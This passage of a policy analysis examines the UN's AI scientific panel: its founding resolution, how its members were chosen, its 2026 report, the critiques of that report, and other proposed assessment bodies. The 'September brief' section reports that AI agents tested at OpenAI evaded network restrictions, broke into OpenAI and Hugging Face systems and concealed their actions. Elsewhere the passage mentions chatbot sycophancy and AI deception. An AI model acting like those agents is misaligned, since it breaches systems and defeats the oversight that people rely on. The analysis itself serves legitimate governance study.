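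The UN General Assembly adopted the final version, usually called resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its full title begins *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The table compares it with the last three drafts described here.

| | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
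| Most members allowed | No limit | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Nominations due consideration | From governments and others | From governments and others | No mention | From governments |
| Military AI | Mentioned only in describing the Compact | Resolution "focuses on" non-military AI | Panel's activities limited to non-military AI | Same as 17 July |

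The March draft required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The 4 June draft only encouraged them to do so, and governments restored the requirement in the resolution. They also narrowed the wording, from "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts in the June draft to "all conflicts of interest". The resolution doesn't specify which interests would disqualify a candidate or who would decide. It requires donations to the panel to be published, but doesn't require the UN to publish candidates' disclosures.

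The resolution limits how many members can share a nationality, so ten Americans from ten universities could not all join. It also limits how many can share an affiliation, which prevents one company from filling four seats with employees from four countries. It does not limit how many members work in the same country or industry.

Rahimi-Midani feared that the limits would exclude excellent candidates, especially those with two nationalities or several employers. That is a real drawback in a field concentrated in a few countries. But a panel chosen purely on publications and prizes would probably have had far more than two Americans, which would have given other governments an easy reason to dismiss it.

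At the adoption, the G77 said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but warned others not to take this as willingness to compromise on its priorities, above all capacity-building. The bloc did gain on nominations, since the final text restored the "due consideration" for governments' candidates that the July draft had dropped. Iran went further, saying that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". The European Union, which had consistently stressed the panel's scientific independence, was pleased with the outcome, according to the UN summary of the meeting.

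### No military subjects

The exclusion of military AI became explicit in stages. The 4 June draft used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the scope of the Global Digital Compact. The 24 June draft stated that the resolution itself did not cover the military development or use of AI. The 17 July draft extended this limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and governments kept that wording.

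This excludes some of the most serious uses of AI, such as choosing targets for air strikes. Global Partners Digital warned in June that the limit could also exclude dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a drone that recognises people can search for earthquake survivors or enemy soldiers, and a model that finds software flaws can help a bank's security team or an army.

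A narrow reading of the bar would let the panel assess all of these systems as long as it did not discuss their use by armed forces. A broad reading would stop it from assessing any system that armies also use, which would rule out much of the research on AI and cyberattacks. The resolution doesn't settle which reading is right and no plenary exists to interpret it, so the panel will have to choose, knowing that governments may object.

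### What the resolution leaves out

Resolution 79/325 devotes about two of its four pages to instructions for the panel. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. Each year they must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report summarizing existing research, and they may add thematic briefs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

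The panel has no plenary, governments do not approve its reports, and the UN cannot change them. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". A few governments therefore could not remove a well-supported finding, as they did in Berlin in 2014, or delay the panel's work for years by arguing over a timetable. But a country with no member on the panel also has no equivalent of the IPCC's approval session. It can speak when the co-chairs report to the General Assembly, but the panel can ignore what it says.

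The resolution also contains no rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides how authors handle drafts, conflicts of interest and disagreements. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on such rules for the AI panel and settled for a vague text, so the co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write and apply the rules. The resolution mentions review only by the panel's own members. It does not require outside experts to check drafts, and it lacks an error-correction procedure, which the IPCC found it needed after its mistake about Himalayan glaciers.

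Some of these omissions could help the panel. Its forty members have a report due every year and might not be able to run two rounds of outside review, and they can change their own rules faster than 193 governments could. But they would be writing the rules that others use to judge them, so outsiders will take the rules more seriously if the panel publishes them and explains its reasons.

The panel has no assured budget. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. It omits the fellowships that the G77 wanted and the outline's promise to publish the panel's work in all six official UN languages.

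Governments gave up control over individual sentences in the panel's reports, but they can still end or rewrite its mandate. The General Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, which the UN expects to happen in 2027. Governments could therefore close the panel before the first members' terms end in February 2029. Members who expect a vote on the panel's future may be tempted to avoid findings that would upset many governments, even if nobody asks them to. The G77 had argued in March that no such review was needed.

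### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Guterres recommended 40 of them, about one in 65, on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed them eight days later.

The published criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, balance by region and gender, and representation of countries at different levels of technological development. UNESCO, the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the applicants. Guterres called this an "independent review" in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, but all three bodies belong to the UN system. The March draft had also named these three as sources of staff for the panel. Governments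 had deleted their names by June, but all three now provide staff for the panel's secretariat.

The FAQ does not explain how the reviewers cut 2,600 names to 40 or how much a government's nomination helped. The IPCC's selection process is also opaque to applicants, but governments elect the bureau that picks the authors. Developing countries had opposed a selection committee for the UN panel because they wanted governments to choose the members, but UN officials ended up choosing them.

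A single list made some kinds of balance, including gender, easier to achieve. Guterres could balance all 40 names together, and the panel has 19 women and 21 men. On the IPBES expert panel, each region fills its own seats, and women have been a clear minority.

Regional balance is looser. By UN regional group, the panel has 15 members from Western Europe and other states (which include the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye), ten from Asia-Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. An equal split, which the March draft proposed for its advisory committee, would have given each group eight members.

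### The vote and the objections

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025 but requested a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (UN (2026)). The other 72 members did not vote. Governments voted on the list of 40 experts as a whole, so they could not reject one expert and keep the rest.

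The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach" and said the UN had neither the mandate nor the expertise for it, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). She said the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

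The first of these objections is weak as a criticism of the panel itself, which has no authority to set rules or even recommend them. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the UN has published little about the selection. But it did not persuade America's allies in Europe and Asia, who voted for the list, as did China and Russia.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Ukrainian delegate said these links raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest.

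The resolution provides no way to settle such a dispute. Neznamov had to disclose these interests, but disclosure does not disqualify anyone. A ban on official roles would also have excluded Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Ukraine might reply that advising a democratic government is different from working for a state bank in a country that has invaded its neighbour. Governments would struggle to agree on a rule that made that distinction.

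Supporters of the panel wanted different things from it. Britain urged the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. This would fill part of the gap governments had left. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" and asked the panel to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran said developing countries must have a voice and benefit from impartial scientific guidance.

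The G77 regretted that anyone had called a vote. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) praised the list's geographical range and asked for assessments of AI's risks, opportunities and governance. It also asked for "impartial and evidence-based advice" aimed at fair and inclusive access to AI. Developing countries can reasonably want such advice, though it is hard to reconcile with a non-prescriptive mandate. A panel can report how unequally computing power is distributed among countries, but advice on achieving fair access assumes that this distribution should change.

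### Counting the members two ways

The UN's *Panel Members* gives each member's nationality and a short description of their work. Both counts in the table use a broad, geographic definition of the Global South that includes all of Asia except Japan, and therefore Türkiye, Israel and South Korea. Narrower definitions leave out Israel and South Korea, which would lower each total by two.

| | By nationality | By country of work |
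|---|---|---|
| Global South | 23 | 15 |
| *of these, Africa* | 8 | 3 |
| *of these, China, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates* | 6 | 6 |
| Global North | 17 | 23 |
| *of these, the United States* | 2 | at least 7 |
| Unclear | 0 | 2 |

Most of the difference comes from six members from the Global South who work in the North. No member from the North works in the South. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, Hoda Heidari of Iran and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis work at American universities. Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt works in Switzerland, Rita Orji of Nigeria in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso in Luxembourg. The profiles of Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan do not show where they are based.

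A few of these placements are debatable. Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, is counted under the Philippines because she co-founded the news site Rappler there, but she is also a professor at Columbia University in New York. Bissyandé also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. The American total includes Martha Palmer, who has retired from the University of Colorado.

Global South nationals make up 58% of the panel, but only 38% of its members work in the Global South, or 43% if the two whose workplaces are unclear also work there. The gap is wider than in the IPCC's seventh assessment, where half the authors are Global South citizens and 42% work there. The panel has only 40 members, though, so each one shifts its figures by 2.5 percentage points.

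The resolution's limit applies to nationality, and most governments will look at the nationality count first. It shows that the UN found qualified people from a wide range of countries. Someone who grew up in Dakar may notice that an AI system fails in Wolof, wherever they now live. But nationality does not show how long a member has lived abroad or whether they still work with people in their home country.

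As with IPCC authors, workplace is a better guide than nationality to the conditions in which members do research and to which government could make their work difficult. By workplace, Africa has three members, one of whom runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Four members are nationals of states on the UN's list of least developed countries, but only Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, at Makerere University in Uganda, has her main post in one. Workplace does not show whether a member has worked with poor countries, however. A researcher in Luxembourg may run projects in Ouagadougou, while one in Singapore may have no such experience.

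The panel is much more international than the team that writes the AI Safety Report. At least 16 of the panel's 40 members work outside Europe and North America, compared with one of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition. These figures don't show whether those 16 will write as much of the text as the other members, and the IPCC's more diverse teams did not share the writing equally.

Most of the panel's members are computer scientists or work in closely related fields. The exceptions include the journalist Maria Ressa, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online. The resolution asks for an "interdisciplinary perspective" but reserves no seats for social scientists, lawyers or economists.

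### Members who work for technology companies

Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Ethiopia), Joëlle Barral (France), Maximilian Nickel (Germany) and Silvio Savarese (Italy) have their main jobs at large American technology companies, respectively Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. A count by nationality doesn't show these ties. At least ten members, a quarter of the panel, work in the United States or for an American employer, although only two are American.

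Companies comment on drafts of the AI Safety Report, but company employees sit on the UN panel as full members. They can explain how developers build and test systems, which outsiders often cannot see. Oweke doubts that governments can shield the panel from undue influence with these four employees on it, and points out that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing their own staff's unfavourable research. An employee may hesitate to sign a finding that hurts their employer, even if nobody tells them to hold back.

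Four of 40 members are too few to control the panel, but that number understates members' commercial interests. At least six others founded, run or work for businesses. Román Orús, for example, is chief scientific officer of the computing company Multiverse, and Vukosi Marivate co-founded the South African company Lelapa AI. University researchers may also depend on grants or computing power from companies, and the UN's short profiles do not list such support. None of these ties proves bias, and a small African start-up does not have the same interests as Google, but readers cannot weigh these ties without seeing the disclosures.

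In a later session with the co-chairs at the General Assembly, the EU asked how the panel manages such conflicts in practice. It wanted safeguards to keep members' employers from joining or gaining access to the panel's internal discussions. Resolution 79/325 contains none, so the members, including the four from these companies, have to write their own.

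## What the UN's AI panel published in 2026 and how it was received

The members of the UN AI panel had to agree on their working methods while writing their first report. They first met on 3 March 2026 and released the report on 1 July, five days before governments were due to discuss it in Geneva. In September they published a brief on one security incident. Both came out far faster than anything from the IPCC or IPBES, but the panel has disclosed little about how it reached its conclusions.

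### A report in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes three months of work, during which it met once in person, for three days, and over 60 times online. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that the writing took "about a month and a half", according to the United Nations transcript. The second edition of the AI Safety Report took 12 months.

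The report runs to 58 pages and cites 386 sources. In a disclaimer, the panel states that it had full discretion over the content, that the text represents a "broad consensus", and that no member has to endorse every point. It adds that the members' agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

Ressa described the agreement differently, saying that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that what remained was "the minimum we all agree on". But the members would not have needed the disclaimer if all 40 had agreed on everything in the text. If some rejected particular findings, readers cannot tell which ones or how many members objected.

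In describing its process, the panel mentions no outside reviewers, no votes and no procedure for members who disagree. It calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests most of this consultation was still to come. Yet in the launch press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said the report's findings on inequality were "independently verified", though neither he nor the panel named anyone who had verified them.

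### Unequal capacity and missing evidence

The panel's most useful finding for poorer countries is that access to AI differs from capacity in AI. A country has access if its people can use a chatbot, and capacity if it can also build, test, adapt or regulate such systems, which takes computing power, trained people and officials who understand the technology.

AI capacity is heavily concentrated in the United States and China. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year and Chinese institutions 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. It finds that even in advanced economies,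 most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

A country that depends on foreign models may have little control over whether they are safe for its people. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

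The panel filled a gap left by the 2026 AI Safety Report, which had dropped its section on the AI divide. Bengio said General Assembly members asked many questions about the divide and the concentration of power when he and Ressa met them on 19 June.

The panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity, the environment and whether governance measures work. On jobs, one American study found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Most research on AI's impacts comes from rich, English-speaking settings, so a labour minister in Senegal would learn little from either result. The panel finds that AI is making biological weapons easier to develop, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

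The panel interpreted its mandate's exclusion of military subjects fairly narrowly. It leaves out military applications and autonomous weapons but covers cyberattacks by criminals and the misuse of biology by non-state groups.

The panel tried to avoid giving advice but did not fully succeed. Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked for recommendations, and both co-chairs declined. Bengio explained that people who had seen the political wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. But the report says that "proactive investment is needed" in the world's neglected languages and cultures. It also suggests that a Global Fund on AI proposed by the Secretary-General "may help", and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. All three endorsements are mild, but the last two favour the UN, which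 houses the panel.

### Who runs the panel and who pays

Gill coordinates the panel's secretariat and also speaks for the UN on digital policy. Nine of the 21 people the report lists in the secretariat, including Gill, work at the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted this office to run the secretariat and had preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies.

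Three people at the United Nations University helped draft and edit the text. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, which should make it harder for UN officials to steer the wording. Another nine, listed as rapporteurs, came from UNESCO, the human rights office and other UN bodies, including the Department of Peace Operations. The panel does not explain what the rapporteurs did or whom they answered to on content. The UN says in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work but may give "substantive support" when the panel asks.

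The panel's members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, so each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The promise does not cover financial interests, so a member could refuse all instructions from an employer and still own shares in it.

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, paid for the panel's work or contributed in kind. The secretariat writes that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without this support. Governments should have expected this when they created the panel "within existing resources", but it means that a body that warns about concentrated power depends on three rich states and a fund built on technology wealth.

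### Is the panel independent?

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of the report, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They reported no evidence of capture but argued that the panel was asking the public to trust it without showing why it should. One of them, Virginia Dignum, supported creating the panel and had served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

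Tucker and colleagues are right about money and interests. The report names the donors but omits the amounts, the conditions, and who gave what. It doesn't separate cash from in-kind help, and it includes no declarations of interests by members. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a committee to review them. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has also received money from the Omidyar Network and disclosed this below the article.

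Their doubts about independence from governments are less convincing. They say it is unclear whether states can filter what the panel publishes, but the UN had already stated that it does not review or approve the findings. Their question about who sets the agenda is better. The panel chose the topics of its report, but it also writes that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States" and doesn't say whether it could refuse one.

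Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement, although its mandate is to document it. This is partly unfair, because the panel does report conflicting studies, as on jobs, and says that experts dispute whether AI interfered in particular elections. But it doesn't report disagreement among its own members. Forty people from such different fields must have differed over questions such as how likely catastrophic outcomes are, and governments would benefit from knowing how they divided and why. The panel also has no equivalent of the IPCC's confidence scale, so a well-established finding can look much like a tentative one.

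A further complaint concerns evidence from AI companies. The panel warns that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that assurance therefore depends on "developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's own claims about capabilities rest on the same kind of evidence, citing benchmark scores and the growing length of tasks that AI agents can complete. These are not the best examples, because the panel took the scores from the research group Epoch AI and the task lengths from the evaluator METR, both outside the companies. But its reference list also includes a blog post by Google's chief executive and Anthropic's own account of a cyber-espionage campaign. The panel could easily mark company sources, as the interim AI Safety Report did, but it does not.

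Finally, critics argue that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent panel members. The report's eight headline findings do not really support the charge, since two mainly concern the growing abilities of advanced systems and the difficulty of overseeing them, while three concern concentration and inequality. The publicity was less balanced. The page introducing the report presents as its "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel says that it focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but does not say how it decided which were pressing. The critics are therefore right on the narrower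 point that the panel should explain its ranking.

They propose five reforms:

1. Publish a method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and handling minority views, including what counts as consensus.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, submitted evidence and replies to expert feedback.
3. Present competing views where members disagree, and use calibrated terms for confidence.
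4. Publish all members' interests and the amounts and conditions of all funding, and set up a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside.
5. Pool donations so that no government's money supports a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

The panel could carry out the first three itself, while the other two depend on governments and the UN. The first would help most for the least effort, because a few pages on method would answer many of the other questions. The second could backfire if it revealed who said what, because members from countries that punish dissent might stop speaking freely. Summaries without names would avoid most of that risk.

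The panel does not seem to have replied publicly. When the September brief appeared, the panel's website listed two publications, the report and the brief, and neither was a set of procedures. In October, three of the five critics still complained of the panel's "structural opacity".

### A definition of AI without its makers

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objected to the report's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares this definition with earlier official ones and finds that the people who build AI have gradually disappeared from such definitions.

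| Definition | Objectives of the system | Autonomy of the system |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Something people design |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Something that varies between systems |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Something people design |
| UN AI panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Something that varies between systems |

Salvaggio argues that the wording affects who gets the blame. The panel writes, for instance, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In Salvaggio's account, companies trained models in ways that strengthened this tendency and released them because their business depends on keeping users engaged. A regulator who reads the panel's version may look for a technical fix rather than examine the companies' incentives. Countries without their own AI researchers are the most likely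 to adopt the panel's language unchanged.

Salvaggio compares the definitions accurately but goes too far in claiming that the people responsible are effectively absent from the report. The panel states that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. In its discussion of persuasion and manipulation, it also identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, as Salvaggio acknowledges. At the launch, Bengio, whom Salvaggio holds partly responsible for the framing, described AI as "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives".

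The panel could correct the definition by adding a sentence saying that people choose a system's goals, data and uses. The underlying dispute about how to describe what models do would be harder to resolve. Salvaggio says that models do not learn to lie, and that developers prompt them in ways that allow lying. Bengio and many other researchers think that training can produce deception that nobody asked for. A scientific panel would serve governments better by setting out both positions and the evidence for each than by adopting one side's vocabulary.

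### The September brief

The panel's second publication raised the same issue. Between May and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI got around restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face, without a human directing each step. The panel published its brief on 21 September, about two months after the last of these events.

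The web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists its main sources as disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. The panel therefore assessed other people's evidence, as its mandate requires, and at least one source came from outside the companies. It concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon one might happen. It reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any.

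The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be ready for world leaders at the General Assembly that week. Neither the web page nor the press release mentions outside review, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), also shows signs of haste, since one member's quotation contains the same sentence twice.

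The repeated sentence does no harm, but the rest of the press release is more dramatic than the panel's cautious summary of the brief. Its claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" became the headline of Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), published the same day. Most officials will see a headline rather than a brief, so the panel needs to check its press releases at least as carefully as its reports.

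Two weeks later, three of the Umeå researchers responded in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated the case mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their developers did not intend. They see it as a familiar failure of security and oversight by a company. In their view, harmful shortcuts were predictable because the agents had a fixed goal and weak rules.

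They also object to the language. The panel explains in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. It adds that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment, which is close to what Salvaggio had asked for in July. But according to the critics, the panel also writes that agents "willingly" gave up a reward for the benefit of their group, which weakens the disclaimer.

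The panel did acknowledge the ordinary explanation. In the press release, it calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", though it then describes the agents' goals and concealment as the graver concern. In the brief, it also discusses legal liability, including how hard it may be to prove what caused a harm or what counts as reasonable care. The critics think liability deserved much more space. The panel is not allowed to recommend making companies liable, but its mandate would let it assess whether liability has made companies in other industries more careful, which would be useful to lawmakers.

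Two months was a reasonable time for a brief on an event that governments were already discussing. A full external review might have delayed it until after the leaders had left. The panel promises to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones available, so readers can see what it changes. But it could have asked a few outside experts, including one or two sceptics, to comment within a week. That would probably have exposed the inconsistent language before publication.

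### Geneva and after

Governments discussed the preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the dialogue (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The programme gave the panel an hour on the first morning, straight after the opening ceremony (eTrade for all, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

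CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports an attendance of more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance at over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. On either count, the panel reached far more governments than the 29 that nominated advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report.

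Attendance does not show that delegates used the report, and they had little time to read it. They received it five days before the meeting. At launch, the UN offered the full text only in English and French, and the executive summary in all six official languages. Many ministers must have settled their main points before the report came out.

According to CADE, the co-chairs' summary stresses the need to move beyond access to AI and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, especially in developing countries. This is almost the wording of one of the panel's headline findings. Delegates may have taken the idea from the report, but developing countries had been asking for capacity-building since the 2025 negotiations. At the Dialogue, the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, asked for financing and capacity-building (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance,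 July 2026*, 2026). The panel may have given these countries figures to support a demand they already had. That would be useful, as the Bali Box was to climate negotiators, but it is weaker evidence of influence than a government changing its position.

CADE does not link any of the summary's themes to the panel or mention any commitment based on the report. Five months is too short for most laws or budgets to draw on a new assessment, so the lack of an obvious example proves little. A better early sign would be a government citing a particular finding, especially one it did not welcome, to explain a decision.

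Secretary-General Guterres has been the report's most prominent supporter. At the launch he told governments "do not wait" and said that "we can no longer say we did not know". On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The call fits the panel's warnings, but Guterres had chosen the panel's members and was already urging international action before it published anything, so the panel may have strengthened his case without changing what he wanted.

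The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test because the panel's next annual report is due to inform it. By then, delegations will have had nearly a year to study the preliminary report and decide what to ask the panel. They will also need the new report early enough, and in enough languages, to prepare their positions with it.

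## Other designs proposed for assessing AI

Experts have the final say over both the UN AI panel's reports and the AI Safety Report. Between August 2024 and October 2025, researchers proposed three other arrangements. Two would have given governments some say over a UN report's text. The third would have relied on a research conference and given governments no role.

### Two reports at different speeds

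In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on international assessments of AI's risks. In the resulting paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that no single body can meet all the requirements of such an assessment because they conflict. A report on only the most advanced systems can come out quickly, but it will frustrate governments that worry more about missing AI's benefits, which may include China, France and many poorer countries. A broader report would interest these governments but give everyone more to argue about. Using only peer-reviewed research would exclude the newest data, much of which companies keep to themselves.

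One proposed design has two reports. The UN would produce a broad report over several years on the benefits and risks of AI. Governments and scientists would shape it together, much as they do at the IPCC. Another organisation would publish a report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text of this second report, and policymakers would do little more than endorse the questions it addresses.

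The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input to its own, and the two teams could share advisers and staff, but neither report should have to wait for the other. Pouget and colleagues also warn the UN against relying on the yearly report alone for its account of advanced AI, because governments that had no part in it might then reject the UN's report too. They point out that an outside report can be influential without a formal link. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government, was good and relevant, so the UN drew on it.

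Pouget and colleagues found no ideal host for the yearly report. The new network of government AI safety institutes had technical staff and contacts with companies, but it had few members and did not include China. The OECD had long experience of producing yearly technical reports, but it had a reputation as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council was the most independent, but much of its funding came project by project. Pouget and colleagues rated the safety institutes "strong" at withstanding political disputes, partly because their governments were on friendly terms. That rating now looks too high, because eighteen months later the United States declined to back the AI Safety Report.

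The slow UN report is the weakest part of the plan. Pouget and colleagues concede that copying the IPCC may be too ambitious, since later bodies have not matched its influence and the IPCC has become more politicised. A report that took five years would also cover AI models that few people still used. A slow report could work better for subjects that change slowly, such as which countries have computing power and trained people.

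### A council of governments with limited powers

Robert Trager of Oxford, a core contributor to the Carnegie paper, soon helped develop a different design. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) responded to the draft resolution of March 2025 by trying to fit government involvement into a yearly UN report.

Four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each would do most of the work. They would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on the economy and society, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals. Each group would report twice a year and could add short reports on urgent topics. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would combine the groups' findings into an annual report. A council of 40 governments, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would review and approve that report.

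The expert committee could not include anyone who worked for a company or a government, or who earned significant consulting fees from one. But each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. A complete ban would have excluded much of the field. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, the share of people with new AI doctorates who stayed in universities fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022, when over 70% went to industry.

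Any government on the council could add a dissenting footnote to the annual report. The council could change the text only if two-thirds of its members (27 of 40) agreed. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that countries attach to treaties. They modelled the council on the governing bodies of the UN's civil aviation and nuclear energy agencies.

IPCC approval is better at keeping false statements out of a summary than at keeping true ones in. The Oxford plan would do the reverse, because no single government could remove anything, but 27 governments together could overrule the experts and insert a claim that the evidence contradicts. The G77's 134 members make up 69% of the UN, so if the council mirrored the UN's membership, they would hold about 28 seats, enough to do this. The danger is fairly remote, because G77 members disagree about a good deal and Morse and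 colleagues wanted the leading AI countries to have automatic seats. Requiring the experts' consent to every amendment would remove the danger.

A second gap is that the proposal does not explain what would happen if 14 governments withheld approval from the whole report, which they could do. The proposal would also need many people, with 75 to 100 members across the four groups and the committee. The groups would meet every two weeks, and most members would have other full-time jobs.

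To help with continuity, each working group would have an organisation as its vice-chair. Morse and colleagues suggested Britain's AI Security Institute for the group on risks, partly because this would make it easier to merge the AI Safety Report with the UN's work. The Carnegie paper had warned that too close a connection could slow or compromise the independent report.

### Consensus at a research conference

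*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus, in which scientists deliberate until they establish what they can agree on. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who had contributed to the AI Safety Report, thinks all the existing efforts leave out the last step. Bommasani considers the AI Safety Report the best synthesis available, but it records existing agreement and is not intended to create more.

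NeurIPS drew over 16,000 people in 2024, and Bommasani wants it to try three inexpensive pilots:

- A standing working group would deliberate throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track, for one year, would invite papers that survey scientists' views, analyse why studies conflict or develop methods for reaching agreement.
- A public debate would tackle a disputed question, with surveys before and after it to show how far researchers agree.

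The results would help NeurIPS decide whether to do more or stop.

Bommasani's sample questions are narrow and technical. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which methods meet that standard. They also disagree about whether regulators should single out models by the computing power used to train them. Agreement on either question would help a regulator, even if politicians still had to decide how strict to be.

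Bommasani expects some researchers to object that the field is too divided, and replies that climate scientists were divided too and that people who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree on how to measure them. This argument is persuasive for questions about tests but less so for catastrophic risks, where, as Bommasani acknowledges, experts disagree most and a search for consensus may play down extreme possibilities.

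The conference would also have to reward careful papers showing that most researchers already agree. NeurIPS judges submissions to its existing position paper track on whether they make "a novel and rigorous contribution to a debate", and such papers might not seem very novel.

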